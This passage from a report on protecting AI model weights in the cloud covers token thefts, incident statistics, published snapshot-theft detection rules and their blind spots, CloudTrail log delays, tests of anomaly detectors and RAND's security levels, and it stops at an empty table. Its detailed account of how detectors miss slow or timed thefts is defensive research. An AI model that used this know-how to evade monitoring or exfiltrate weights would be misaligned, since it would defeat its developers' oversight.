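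| Salesloft Drift, 2025 | Whatever Salesforce activity records its subscription included | Requests made with Drift's tokens, across all customers | Activity on Salesloft's own systems, where the thieves stole the tokens |
| UNC3944, 2024 | Sign-ins and data access in its online applications, and help-desk records | Requests from the copying tool | The copying job and its destination, in an account that the thief controlled |
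| Anodot, 2026 | Snowflake histories under Anodot's identity, and S3 object logs if it had turned them on | Use of Anodot's tokens across all customers | Activity on Anodot's own systems, where the thieves stole the tokens |

In the Drift and Anodot cases, the victims could not see the theft of the tokens. Their records would have started when the thieves used the tokens, and would have shown that activity under the name of a service the victims had approved. The integrator could see the break-in but not necessarily how the thieves used the tokens afterwards, since the thieves could send requests to the platform from another computer. Only the platform could have noticed that the use of one integrator's tokens had changed in many customers' accounts at once.

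A victim can only get the integrator's logs by asking for them, and the integrator may not answer. Anodot did not respond to The Record's request for comment. RH-ISAC advises companies to write incident response plans and breach notification duties into their contracts with such services. To investigate a token theft properly, a customer would also need contract terms on how long the integrator keeps its access logs and how quickly it must hand them over.

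## Incident statistics and surveys of cloud configuration

Individual cases show how thefts from cloud accounts happen, but not how common each kind is. Security companies publish evidence on frequency in counts of incidents among their clients and in surveys of how customers have set up their cloud accounts. Google, its subsidiary Mandiant, CrowdStrike and Datadog all publish such figures, and all sell cloud services or security products, so they benefit when readers take the threat seriously. Their samples differ, so percentages that look comparable can describe very different incidents.

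### Two datasets in one Google report

Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) covers the second half of 2025, despite its title. In one chapter, Google attributes 83 per cent of cloud break-ins to identity problems, but in another it gives software flaws as the most common way in, at 44.5 per cent.

The figures come from separate datasets. The 83 per cent comes from Mandiant's work for clients on all major clouds and on SaaS platforms (vendor-run online applications such as Salesforce). The 44.5 per cent comes from Google Cloud alone, and Google warns that this dataset is a subset of what it observed and may not represent all customers. A dash in the table means the dataset has no such category.

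| Way in, second half of 2025 | Mandiant's clients, all clouds and SaaS | Google Cloud only |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing by phone, email or other means | 31% | – |
| Compromise of a trusted third party | 21% | – |
| Stolen credentials | 21% | – |
| Malicious insiders | 7% | – |
| Malicious code in software packages | 3% | – |
| Weak or absent credentials | – | 27.2% |
| Misconfiguration | 7% | 21.0% |
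| Software flaws | 2% | 44.5% |
| Exposed interfaces | – | 4.9% |
| Other | 8% | 2.5% |

The first five rows add up to the 83 per cent, so "identity" includes tokens stolen from a connected service and employees who misuse their own logins. Stolen credentials in the narrow sense account for only 21 per cent.

Much of the gap between the datasets probably comes from what the victims were running. A SaaS vendor patches its own software, so a thief who wants one customer's data usually needs a login. A company that rents virtual machines has to patch the programs it installs on them, and Google found that intruders mostly exploited known flaws in such programs.

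The victims also enter the datasets for different reasons. Some intruders on Google Cloud only wanted computing power and installed cryptocurrency miners within about 48 hours of a flaw's disclosure. A company can often deal with a miner by rebuilding the server and is more likely to hire Mandiant when someone has taken its data.

Mandiant's figures for the whole of 2025 differ widely by type of incident, even though the same company compiled them. Google Cloud's *Announcing M-Trends 2026* (2026) lists software exploits as the most common way in across all of Mandiant's investigations, at 32 per cent. According to SecurityWeek (2026), phone-based phishing was the most common in cloud cases, at 23 per cent, and exploits accounted for only 6 per cent.

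An AI developer has reason to worry about both routes. An intruder may be able to exploit a flaw in a program on a server that can read the weights and collect the server's credential, much as Paige Thompson did through Capital One's misconfigured firewall. Incident statistics would list the flaw as the way in, even though the thief would download the weights with a stolen credential.

### How many incidents the percentages describe

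On Google Cloud, the share of break-ins through weak or absent credentials fell from 47.1 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 27.2 per cent in the second. The share through software flaws rose from 2.9 to 44.5 per cent. Google Cloud suggests that its stronger default settings may have blocked easier ways in and pushed intruders towards software flaws.

Google doesn't publish the number of incidents, but its percentages strongly suggest that the totals were small. Every figure for the first half of the year matches a whole number of incidents out of 34, and every figure for the second half matches a whole number out of 81. No smaller totals fit, and matches this close would be unlikely if the real totals were in the hundreds or thousands.

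| Way in | First half of 2025 | Inferred incidents | Second half of 2025 | Inferred incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak or absent credentials | 47.1% | 16 of 34 | 27.2% | 22 of 81 |
| Misconfiguration | 29.4% | 10 of 34 | 21.0% | 17 of 81 |
| Exposed interfaces | 11.8% | 4 of 34 | 4.9% | 4 of 81 |
| Software flaws | 2.9% | 1 of 34 | 44.5% | 36 of 81 |

(Thirty-six out of 81 is 44.4 per cent. Google's 44.5 is the sum of two rounded figures, 30.9 and 13.6.)

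If these totals are right, credential break-ins increased, and their share fell because software cases rose from one to 36. That weakens Google's explanation, since closing an easy route should reduce the number of break-ins through it. But Google may have recorded a larger part of the activity in the second half of the year, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

Many of the 36 cases could also stem from one flaw, React2Shell, in a popular tool for building websites. Intruders began exploiting it in December 2025, within days of its disclosure. Security Boulevard's *Google Cloud Security Threat Horizons Report #13 (H1 2026) Is Out!* (2026), an unofficial post from Google's side, cautions against attributing the rise to AI when "a dozen more mundane answers may be correct".

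Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) changes the meaning of the 44.5 per cent figure by presenting it as Google's estimate for cloud incidents in general in the first half of 2026. Datadog's own data suggest that software flaws have become a bigger problem since Google's count. The median cloud service had four known high or critical vulnerabilities in February 2026 and 16 in November, after AI models began helping researchers find flaws much faster. But Datadog did not count how many of these reported vulnerabilities led to break-ins.

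### Data theft with and without extortion

In Mandiant's half of the report, intruders targeted data in 73 per cent of incidents. In 45 per cent of all incidents, they stole data but had not tried to extort the victim by the time Mandiant was working on the case. In another 28 per cent, there were signs of extortion. The thefts without extortion were therefore about 62 per cent of all data thefts. A theft of model weights by someone who wanted to run them privately would belong in this group.

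Google Cloud describes a case in which a group linked to Iran kept access to one organisation for more than two years and took nearly a terabyte of proprietary data, close to the size of Mistral Large 4. Spread evenly over two years, a terabyte is about 1.4 GB a day, so an alarm set on daily volume would probably miss it. Google doesn't describe how the group spread the transfers over time.

The 45 per cent figure is an uncertain measure of quiet theft. It may be too high because some thieves make their demands later. Reporting later linked Google's main example, the Drift campaign, to the extortion demand against Grubhub. The figure may also be too low because it leaves out undiscovered thefts.

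Google also doesn't break the 73 per cent down by how the data left, so the figure can't show how often thieves use shared snapshots, server-side copies, direct downloads or platform exports.

Growth rates are hard to interpret without the starting number. Help Net Security's *Suppliers, logins, and AI tools are all becoming attack paths* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike saw cloud-focused cybercrime rise by 171 per cent in a year, while intrusions overall rose by about 4 per cent. The 171 per cent could be a rise from 100 cases to 271 or from 1,000 to 2,710. CrowdStrike also describes an intrusion that went from account takeover to data theft in less than five minutes, which is about the average time AWS's audit log takes to deliver an entry.

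### Insiders and cloud storage

Employees who work on a model may need to read its weights, so a developer also has to consider theft by its own staff. The same Google Cloud report summarises a study in which one of the company's researchers analysed 1,002 cases of malicious insiders from public US legal documents. The insiders took data in 909 of these cases. They did so during their employment in 771 cases and after it ended in 255 (28% of the thefts), with 117 cases in both groups.

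Email was the most common route overall from 2008 to 2025, but its use was declining. Cloud services grew fastest, and Google expects them to overtake email soon.

The "cloud" category includes theft through both personal storage, such as Dropbox, and the company's own cloud account. An upload to Dropbox from an office computer crosses the company's gateway, where egress is monitored. Some insiders instead changed the permissions on company storage to share files with their personal accounts, then downloaded the files from outside the company network. That download would not cross the gateway, though the provider's log might record the permission change. Google doesn't give separate figures for the two, so the growth in cloud theft doesn't show how much more data now bypasses the gateway.

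In 35 per cent of the thefts, the insider used more than one route, such as email and a cloud service, which gives a defender more than one chance to notice. But the study covers only insiders who were caught and pursued through the US legal system, so it may under-represent routes that leave little evidence.

Mandiant's cases give a rough idea of how insiders compare with outside thieves. Insiders were the way in for 7 per cent of its cloud incidents in the second half of 2025 and, SecurityWeek reports, 14 per cent over the full year. The samples differ because the half-year figure also includes clients of Mandiant's monitoring service. Google says all the insider cases in the 7 per cent happened outside Google Cloud, but it has a commercial interest in saying so, and without a case count this is little evidence that its customers are safer.

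Outsiders also try to recruit insiders. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are recruiting the people who hold cloud logins* reports that Intel 471, a company that monitors criminal forums, counted 41 posts about insiders in 2025. Nineteen were from people seeking an insider and 14 from people claiming to have one. Much of the recruitment happens in private channels, so the real number is probably higher.

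### Who notices an intrusion

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives figures on how victims learned of the targeted attacks that Mandiant investigated in 2025. The sample includes attacks on companies' own networks as well as on cloud accounts.

| Who first alerted the victim | All investigations | Ransomware cases |
|---|---|---|
| The victim's own staff or tools | 52% | 41% |
| An outside party | 34% | 15% |
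| The attackers | 14% | 44% |

The share of victims who found the intrusion themselves rose from 43 per cent in 2024. This is an improvement, but the figure includes victims who first noticed any malicious activity, even if they did not detect the theft. It would include LastPass, although the intruder had copied its backups before the alert.

The median time from break-in to discovery rose from 11 days to 14, but for espionage it was 122 days. In at least half of the espionage cases, therefore, a 90-day log such as CloudTrail's free history would no longer have included the day of the break-in by the time of discovery. Mandiant reports an average of 393 days for intrusions that used a backdoor called BRICKSTORM, and it advises companies to keep logs for longer than 90 days.

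### Old access keys

Surveys of cloud settings can find weaknesses even if nobody has noticed a theft. Datadog can check its customers' accounts directly, and its 2026 survey covers a sample of thousands of organisations that use AWS, Azure or Google Cloud. These customers pay for monitoring, so they may be more careful than average. Datadog also sells tools that find the weaknesses it counts.

One of those weaknesses is the long-lived access key, which keeps working until someone cancels it. The table combines the 2026 survey with figures from Datadog (2025). The 2026 percentages cover only identities with at least one active key, and Datadog used the oldest key when an identity had several.

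| Type of identity | Key over one year old, 2025 | Key over one year old, 2026 | Key over three years old |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS users | 59% | 57% | 20% in 2023, 30% in 2026 |
| Google Cloud service accounts | 55% | 59% | About 17% in 2023, 29% in 2026 |
| Applications in Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service | 40% | 34% | About 17% in 2024, about 13% in 2026 |

Datadog published the share of keys created in the past year for 2026, and the third column is the remainder.

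An old key has had more time to leak, and a thief can use it long after the leak. Google Cloud describes a break-in from late 2025 in which the intruders used AWS keys that probably first leaked in a 2022 incident at a password manager company. But age alone doesn't show how much damage a key could do, and Datadog doesn't separate keys by what they can access. A new key that can read and decrypt a model's weights is more dangerous than a three-year-old key that opens only a public price list.

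Temporary credentials reduce the problem but don't remove it. Among Datadog's customers who use GitHub's automated jobs with AWS, 54 per cent now rely only on temporary credentials, up from 45 per cent in 2025. But UNC6426 gained administrator rights through a connection between GitHub and AWS that used temporary credentials.

### Data perimeters and settings that Datadog didn't count

Datadog found that 55 per cent of organisations on AWS had some form of data perimeter in 2026, up from 40 per cent a year earlier. This is a generous count, because one relevant condition in one rule on one bucket is enough to qualify. The breakdown is more informative:

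| Where the organisation sets the rule | 2025 | 2026 | What the rule can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| On individual buckets | 33% | 47% | Downloads and copies from those buckets |
| On private endpoints | 13% | 19% | Copies to outside buckets through those endpoints |
| Across accounts, on users | 0.7% | 2.3% | Many actions by the company's own identities, including snapshot sharing |
| Across accounts, on stored data and other resources | 0.1% | 0.4% | Outside access to any of the company's buckets |

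At most 2.7 per cent of organisations use either kind of rule across accounts, so most of those that Datadog credits with a perimeter have protected only particular buckets or endpoints. A rule on the bucket that holds a model's weights does not stop a thief from sharing a snapshot of a server disk that also holds them.

Datadog may also have missed some protections. It searched for rules with conditions about accounts, organisations or networks, but a company can ban snapshot sharing outright without such a condition.

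The survey doesn't measure how many customers log reads of stored files, so it can't show how many would have a record of a direct download. To show that, a survey would have to check whether logging covers the buckets with sensitive data, since a company might log only a test bucket. The survey also doesn't measure how many customers have left snapshots public, but that count would be less useful for detecting theft, because thieves can share snapshots privately.

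## Detection rules and anomaly detectors under test

Surveys of cloud settings can show which protections a company has, but not whether an alert would go off during a theft. Defenders can test this by staging a harmless theft, or by feeding logs from a simulated theft into their monitoring software. Researchers have also tested detectors that learn what normal activity looks like, mostly using simulated attacks.

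### Replaying a simulated theft

In a live test, a defender shares a snapshot of dummy data between two accounts that the company owns, notes the time and waits for an alert. Replaying recorded logs takes less work. Splunk, which makes software for searching and analysing logs, publishes a recording called *Aws Snapshot Exfil*. It contains the CloudTrail entries from a simulated snapshot theft on July 20, 2021, in two formats. The defender loads a file with Splunk's script or by hand, then checks whether the company's rule detects the theft.

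A replay can expose a rule that searches for the wrong field name, but a recording from 2021 can't reveal problems caused by later changes to AWS's log format. A replay also starts with log entries already in the monitoring system, so it doesn't test whether the customer's logs would have captured the theft, how late the entries would have arrived or whether anyone would have responded. This limitation matters most for direct downloads, because a rule for them can pass every replay and still never fire in an account that keeps AWS's default logging, which doesn't record them.

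The 2021 recording doesn't seem to get much use, since Splunk lists no current detection that uses it for testing. Splunk's *AWS Exfiltration via EC2 Snapshot*, a rule for the same kind of theft, has passed a test on recorded data, but that shows only that the rule fires on an example of the theft it was written for, not how often it would fire on legitimate work.

### Four rules for a shared snapshot

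Splunk, Datadog, Palo Alto Networks and Elastic all publish rules for detecting snapshot theft, but the same theft may trigger some of these rules and not others.

| Rule | What sets it off | Thefts it can miss | Likely false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splunk | Two or more kinds of snapshot request from one user and address within five minutes | Sharing an old snapshot without another such request | Backup software that creates one snapshot and deletes another |
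| Datadog's *AWS EBS Snapshot possible exfiltration* | Creating a snapshot and changing snapshot permissions within 15 minutes | Sharing an old snapshot, or sharing a new one later | Migration jobs that create and share snapshots |
| Palo Alto Networks' *A cloud snapshot of AWS database or storage was modified or shared* | Sharing a snapshot | Thefts in the first 14 days, and alerts that staff skip because of their low rating | Routine sharing, mostly rated "informational" |
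| Elastic | Every successful grant of permission to use a disk snapshot | Sharing a machine image, which produces a different event | All legitimate snapshot sharing |

The Splunk and Datadog rules require a sequence of events, which cuts false alarms at companies that often share existing snapshots. But the first snapshot of a large disk may take longer than Datadog's 15-minute limit, so the rule could miss a thief who waits for the snapshot to finish before sharing it.

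The Splunk rule has two further weaknesses. It can fire when nobody has shared anything, because it needs only two of four kinds of request: creating a snapshot, checking who may use it, changing who may use it, and deleting it. It also groups requests into fixed five-minute slots, so it doesn't count requests at 10:04 and 10:06 together.

Palo Alto Networks' detector needs 14 days of logs before it becomes active and uses a 30-day training period. It rates a shared snapshot "informational", or "low" if someone has made the snapshot public or shared it with an unknown AWS account. Those ratings suit a company that routinely shares snapshots, but at one that shares a snapshot with an outsider twice a year, they could put the best evidence of a theft at the bottom of the list of alerts. The detector might also treat a thief's account as known if that account received snapshots during the training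 period.

Elastic's rule rates every share "medium", so an analyst must rule out harmless causes, such as backup jobs or a user adding the owner's account number, which has no effect. A company could remove many of these alerts automatically by checking the recipient against a list of approved accounts, as MITRE suggests. Splunk provides an empty filter where a customer could add such a list.

### How long log entries take to arrive

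A rule can't fire until the log entry arrives. AWS says CloudTrail takes about five minutes on average to deliver one. To check this, Cox (2023), in *How fast is CloudTrail today?*, took a week of logs from the AWS accounts of Tracebit, which sells decoys for detecting intruders, and compared the time of each event with the time CloudTrail saved the file containing it.

The average delay was about two and a half minutes, and 99 per cent of entries arrived within just over five minutes. Fewer than one in 3,000 took over 10 minutes, but the slowest took more than 16 hours, which Cox could not explain.

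Entries took longer to arrive where there was little activity. In the busiest region of Tracebit's busiest account, the average was 2 minutes 44 seconds, while in its quietest region nearly every entry took five minutes. Cox's explanation is that the first event starts a five-minute timer, and CloudTrail saves the collected events when it runs out. If events arrive steadily, they wait two and a half minutes on average, but an isolated event waits the full five. A developer who keeps weights in a separate, quiet account should therefore plan for a five-minute delay. These figures come from one company, and Cox warns that other workloads may give different results.

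Alerts can take longer to arrive than log entries. A single customer of Panther, another security company, reported about 15 minutes between an event and its alert. That figure includes processing time after log delivery, which Cox didn't measure. Outages can add hours. In August 2022, AWS warned customers in one region of delays of up to four hours, according to IsDown's *CloudTrail event delivery delays* (2022).

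A rule's schedule can delay detection more than the delivery time does. Splunk's rule is off by default. With its standard settings, it runs once an hour and searches events that are 10 to 70 minutes old, so an event waits about 40 minutes on average. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) reports a similar effect in a simulated company, where releasing alerts in hourly batches raised the median detection time from 3 seconds to about 39 minutes.

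The fastest paid copy of a 1.05 TB snapshot takes about 33 minutes. If a thief started one immediately after sharing the snapshot, the chance that Splunk's hourly search would come too late is:

(70 − 33) ÷ 60 ≈ 62 per cent.

The 10-minute gap gives slow entries time to arrive before the search runs. But the search selects events by when they happened, so an entry that arrives after the search for its hour will never trigger the rule. Based on Cox's measurements, this should affect fewer than one entry in 3,000. Elastic's rule instead checks entries that reached the monitoring system in the past six minutes. It would catch even the entry that took 16 hours to arrive, though far too late to stop the copy.

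### Ten million reads a day

False alarms depend on how common the monitored event is as well as on how accurate the detector is. Suppose a company's programs read stored files 10 million times a day, and a detector wrongly flags only 0.001 per cent of honest reads:

10,000,000 × 0.00001 = 100 false alerts a day.

Checking 100 false alerts a day at 10 minutes each takes almost 17 hours, or the full working day of two analysts. Over a year, the company gets 36,500 false alerts. If a thief downloads the 68 files of one model that year and the detector flags every download, fewer than one alert in 500 is real. Staff who have found nothing in the first few hundred alerts may well stop checking them carefully.

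Now suppose the same company shares snapshots 20 times a day, but only twice a month with an account that isn't on its approved list. A rule that fires on every share produces 7,300 alerts a year. A rule that fires only for unlisted accounts produces 24, and a single theft brings the total to 25. One alert in 25 is real because shares with unlisted accounts are rare and the company knows which accounts it trusts, so the rule can check a list instead of looking for unusual behaviour.

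File reads have no equally simple test, because a thief's download can look like a server loading the model. Checking AWS's five-minute summaries instead of individual reads can reduce false alarms. If 200 programs are active all day and each produces one summary every five minutes, the detector checks 57,600 summaries instead of 10 million reads. At the same error rate, that gives about one false alert every two days. The error rate might change, though, and an analyst would still need the individual entries to find out which files someone took.

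AWS (2025) extended its anomaly detector, CloudTrail Insights, to data events in November 2025. It finds unusual rates of requests and errors, such as a surge in deleted files. It could expose a thief who downloads a whole archive that nobody normally reads. It would be much less useful for a bucket where servers load the same model 1,000 times a day, because one more download raises reads by 0.1 per cent.

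### Detectors that learn from CloudTrail

Pandey, Singh and Pathak (2026), in *Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation*, report some of the best results for a learned detector. They generated 8,500 artificial CloudTrail records, each with eight measures such as the reputation of the source address and the number of requests per hour. Their main detector was an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the records at random and gives the highest anomaly scores to those isolated after only a few splits. It found 91.2 per cent of the attacks, and 94.4 per cent of its alerts were correct.

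Attacks made up 15 per cent of the records, far more than in real logs. The false-positive rate, the share of harmless records that the system flagged, was 6.7 per cent. Travelling staff, automated software deployments and after-hours maintenance caused about 90 per cent of these errors. Adjusting for them lowered the rate to 4.1 per cent, which would still mean 410,000 false alerts a day for a system with 10 million daily reads.

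The figures are also inconsistent. If 15 per cent of records are attacks and the system finds 91.2 per cent of them, a false-positive rate of 6.7 per cent means only about 71 per cent of alerts are correct. Pandey and colleagues also labelled records as attacks using a risk score based on the same eight measures, so the detector may partly have learned to reproduce their formula. They call their results indicative, and the study is weak evidence about real thefts.

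CrowdStrike's researchers used real logs. Nandan, Brautbar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Improved Anomaly Detection for Cloud Cybersecurity via Graph Neural Networks*, collected 60 days of CloudTrail entries from five organisations, with between 4.9 million and 38.5 million entries each. Their model treats the logs as a network that links accounts to the buckets and other resources they use. It learns which links are normal and flags unlikely ones. They trained it on the first 95 per cent of each log and tested it on the rest, about three days. A cloud security expert then rated every alert from the model and from a set of conventional rules:

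| Expert's rating | Graph model | Conventional rules |
|---|---|---|
| No risk | 942 | 3,282 |
| Low | 114 | 75 |
| Medium or higher | 10 | 1 |
| Total | 1,066 | 3,358 |

The graph model produced fewer than a third as many alerts and found more events that worried the expert. Most of the organisations got about one alert an hour, which a team could check. But the expert saw no risk in 88 per cent of the model's alerts, and seven of the ten most serious came from a single organisation. Some of those seven involved people who had connected S3 to their computers as a network drive and were making destructive requests, which is risky but not necessarily theft.

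The study has no detection rate because the expert didn't review events that neither method had flagged. In one known case, the graph model missed a manual bucket deletion that the conventional rules flagged. It treated the deletion as routine because the same account had often used that bucket. For each read of a stored file, the model keeps only the bucket's name, not the file's. If an attacker steals an identity that normally reads one small file in a bucket and uses it to download all the weights stored there, the model may therefore treat the downloads as routine.

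### Combining weak signals

Canale tested many detectors on the same simulated data and compared how many attacks each found when limited to 10 false alarms a day. The simulation was based on Google's published descriptions of its systems. It had 200 employees, 35 kinds of log, about 415,000 events a day and 26 types of attack, including a personal job that loads a production AI model.

| Method | False alarms a day | Attacks found | Found within 10 false alarms a day |
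|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patterns for single events | 4,640 | 73% | 0% |
| Comparison with each user's or program's past behaviour | 317 | 56% | 7% |
| Combined signals, with common ones discounted | 30 | 62% | 49% |
| The same, with rules adjusted to the company | 11 | 63% | 63% |
| The same, also combining signals from linked users, devices and programs | 19 | 71% | 71% |

The best methods discount signals that fire often. A signal with score *s* that fires *f* times a day receives the weight:

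*w* = *s* ÷ (1 + *f*/10).

A signal with a score of 0.8 therefore has a weight of 0.73 if it fires once a day, but only 0.03 if it fires 300 times. Each new signal about the same user or program raises the current risk *r* to:

1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*).

Two signals with a weight of 0.5 each give a risk of 0.75, which is above the alarm threshold of 0.7. A strange login and an unusual file read can therefore set off an alarm together, even if neither would alone.

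Every method that kept within 10 false alarms a day missed large data exports that appeared in only one log. Canale then added baselines that compared the amount read or copied with the normal amount for that hour, and the best system found 29 of 39 such thefts without more false alarms. Baselines that ignored the time of day found 24, and nightly backups set off all of their false alarms. These thefts involved databases and copies between sites rather than weights, but a developer whose servers load models on a schedule could use the same method. Canale added the baselines after seeing which attacks the system had missed, so the result doesn't show how well they would detect new attacks.

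Detection was much worse for unfamiliar attacks. Canale adjusted the rules using 16 types of attack and wrote the other 10 afterwards. The system that combined linked signals detected 97 per cent of the first group but only 30 per cent of the second. The second group included the simulated weight theft, which used the job that loads a production AI model.

Canale also had language models review the alerts. The models removed about 90 per cent of the false alarms but dismissed every alert for 31 to 44 per cent of the attacks that the earlier stage had found. Setting fixed limits on which alerts the models could close reduced the number of attacks missed this way. With these limits, a complete system using Google's Gemini 4 found 61 per cent of attacks at 5.8 false alarms a day, but only 17 per cent of attacks of the 10 new types.

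Even these results are probably optimistic. The simulation had about 35 attacks a day among 200 people, while a real company of that size might go months without one. The simulated employees also behaved more alike than real people do. When Canale made the simulated company ten times larger, one of the better methods found only 32 per cent of attacks within the false-alarm limit, down from 62 per cent.

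### Slow thefts and missing logs

Short tests can't measure how well a detector would catch a patient thief. Canale's main simulations covered 36 hours and the CrowdStrike test about three days, but the Iran-linked group that took nearly a terabyte had access for more than two years.

Canale's method also gives older evidence less weight by halving the risk score every six hours, which leaves one-sixteenth of it after a day. Keeping evidence for longer would help against slow thefts, but when Canale raised the halving time from 1 hour to 24, false alarms rose from 9.7 to 120 a day. The CrowdStrike model has a related problem because it adapts to new behaviour as it runs. If a thief returns to the same bucket every week, the model may come to treat the visits as normal.

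Losing a few log entries does little harm to detection. When Canale delayed some entries and removed 2 per cent of them, one method's detection rate fell from 62 to 58 per cent. Removing all the logs from running programs and servers cut it from 72 to 28 per cent. An AWS customer without object logging has a similar gap in its logs.

Canale's test on real sign-in logs from Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US shows how hard detection is with a single data source. The logs covered 1.05 billion events over 58 days, including attacks staged by the laboratory's testers. Comparing each user with their past behaviour produced about 32,000 false alarms a day, because honest users often signed in to machines they had never used. Even with a limit of 100 false alarms a day, Canale's methods produced only one correct alert, which contained evidence from 19 of the 169 attacks.

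## How AI developers hold weights in the cloud and what they disclose about protecting them

A detector can only help if it monitors the storage that holds the weights, and developers usually keep a model's weights in several places. A training run saves them to storage, researchers copy them for experiments, and every machine that runs the model for users has to load them. If a developer sells access to the model through other companies' clouds, those clouds usually hold copies too.

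### Where the copies are

RAND (2024), an American research organisation, considered five environments in which a developer may need to protect weights: the systems that train the model, the research systems where staff adapt it, the machines that run it for employees, the machines that run it for paying customers, and the premises of any outside organisation that runs its own copy.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses most of these. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) lists older Claude models as available through Anthropic's own service and through Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft Azure, which sell access to many companies' models. A government version runs in AWS's Secret and Top Secret clouds for users with security clearances. Some adapted models run on both Bedrock and Anthropic's own service, and others are used only within the company.

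In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Habryka notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft list many regions where customers can use Claude, and concludes that a large number of their data centres hold its weights. This is probably right, although a provider could offer a model in one region and run it in another.

Restricting who can use a model doesn't necessarily reduce the number of copies of its weights. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, notes that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights. Mythos 5 is available by invitation only, while Fable 5 is more widely available and has more software to block dangerous requests. A thief who took the weights from a machine running Fable 5 would also have Mythos 5, and could run it without the blocking software.

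A thief needs only one copy of the weights and can choose the least protected. RAND lists "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data" among the ways to steal weights. The backups at LastPass and the test servers at the DNC were copies of this kind. For a model, such a copy might be an old checkpoint in a forgotten storage bucket or a snapshot of a server that once ran the model. RAND therefore recommends keeping all copies on a small number of monitored systems, which becomes harder as a developer adds cloud partners.

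Anthropic is also moving some of this work to machines it controls more directly. In October 2026, it added security goals for its own data centres and for "bare-metal" deployments, in which its software runs directly on a physical server rather than in a cloud provider's virtual machine. This reduces the number of outside staff near the weights, but Anthropic must then provide the guards, access controls and logs that a cloud provider would otherwise supply.

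### RAND's 38 attack vectors

RAND based its framework on published evidence and interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies. It identified 38 "attack vectors", or ways to make progress towards stealing weights, and sorted them into nine categories. The table shows the examples most relevant to weights in a cloud account.

| Category | Vectors | Examples |
|---|---|---|
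| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a known flaw in software that nobody has updated |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking staff, guessing passwords, using exposed keys, expanding the access gained |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Exploiting a flaw in the software that checks credentials |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Wrong settings, less secure copies, weaker ways to sign in |
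| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Training another model to imitate the answers |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Eavesdropping, reading signals that equipment gives off |
| Physical access | 7 | Reaching devices in other locations, breaking hardware protections |
| Supply chain | 3 | Compromising a service the developer uses, or a vendor with access to information |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery, extortion, placing a job candidate |

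Most of the thefts described earlier, including Capital One, LastPass and the Snowflake campaign, began with one of the four credential vectors. The three ways to bypass the main security system cover badly configured storage and forgotten copies. RAND doesn't list sharing a snapshot or copying between buckets as separate vectors. A thief who did either would normally have used one of these seven vectors first, so a developer could work through the whole list without checking whether it would detect the copying.

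RAND's framework also has no separate category for attacks through the cloud provider. Such an attack could fall under supply chain, physical access or human intelligence, for instance if someone bribed a data centre technician. The experts disagreed most about these categories and relatively little about stolen credentials and wrong settings. The framework is therefore a better guide to theft through the customer's account than to theft by the provider's staff.

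For each vector, RAND estimated how likely a single operation was to succeed against an average technology company, on a scale from 1 to 5. It gave separate scores for five kinds of attacker, from amateurs to the best-resourced state agencies. Eight vectors were probably infeasible for the three weakest kinds of attacker but feasible for at least one of the two strongest. The scores summarise expert opinion, and RAND warns that they may be too low because most advanced operations never become public.

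### Five security levels

RAND then defined five security levels, each matched to one kind of attacker. The measures below are some of those that affect storage, access and monitoring in a cloud account.

| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Measures added |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, an audit trail, basic encryption of weights |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Encryption keys in a key management system, logs of all sensitive interactions, monitoring of copies |
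| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Central storage, approval by more than one person, automatic anomaly detection, decoys |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, limits on output built into hardware, hardware protection for logs |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The strictest protections |

The step from SL2 to SL3 affects employees most. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2, but that level isn't designed to stop them. At SL3, authorised staff work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. RAND argues that this is practical because most uses of a model don't require anyone to read the complete files. The servers that run the model still have to load all the weights, so SL3 reduces the number of people who can read them more than the number of machines that can.

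SL4's limit on output is effective because of the files' size. Suppose the hardware around a storage system can send no more than 10 megabits per second. For the 1.05 TB model used as an example earlier, the calculation is:

1.05 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits ÷ (10⁷ bits per second) = 840,000 seconds, or almost ten days.

The limit works only if every route out of storage passes through that hardware. A developer can arrange this in its own isolated facility, but not in an ordinary cloud account, where server-side copies bypass the developer's equipment.

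RAND describes the measures at each level as estimated minimum requirements, not as a certification standard. Nobody has shown by experiment that a company with every SL3 measure would stop a criminal syndicate.

### Algorithmic insights

A rival may not need the weights if it can learn how the developer made them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to the techniques and design knowledge behind a model. It lists 44 attack vectors and adds a second set of five security levels, which build on the levels for weights.

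These insights are valuable because they save computing power. From 2012 to 2023, the computing power that language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. But an insight may fit in a short document or an engineer's memory, where monitoring for large transfers would not detect it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues instead recommend dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it.

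Someone with the weights can work out some of the techniques used to make them, so protecting insights requires protecting the weights first. A company can protect its weights without protecting its insights equally well, and might reasonably choose SL4 for the weights and only SL2 for the insights.

### What Anthropic claims

Anthropic applies protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, to its most capable models. When it introduced them in May 2025, Anthropic said they included limits on outgoing bandwidth, approval by two people, control over the software on employees' computers, and formal procedures for changes. It aimed these protections at attackers not backed by a state.

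According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists ten controls. Five of them directly affect the paths by which data leaves a cloud account. The last two columns are inferences from how those paths work, because Anthropic hasn't published the details of each control.

| Control | What it should make harder | What it could leave open |
|---|---|---|
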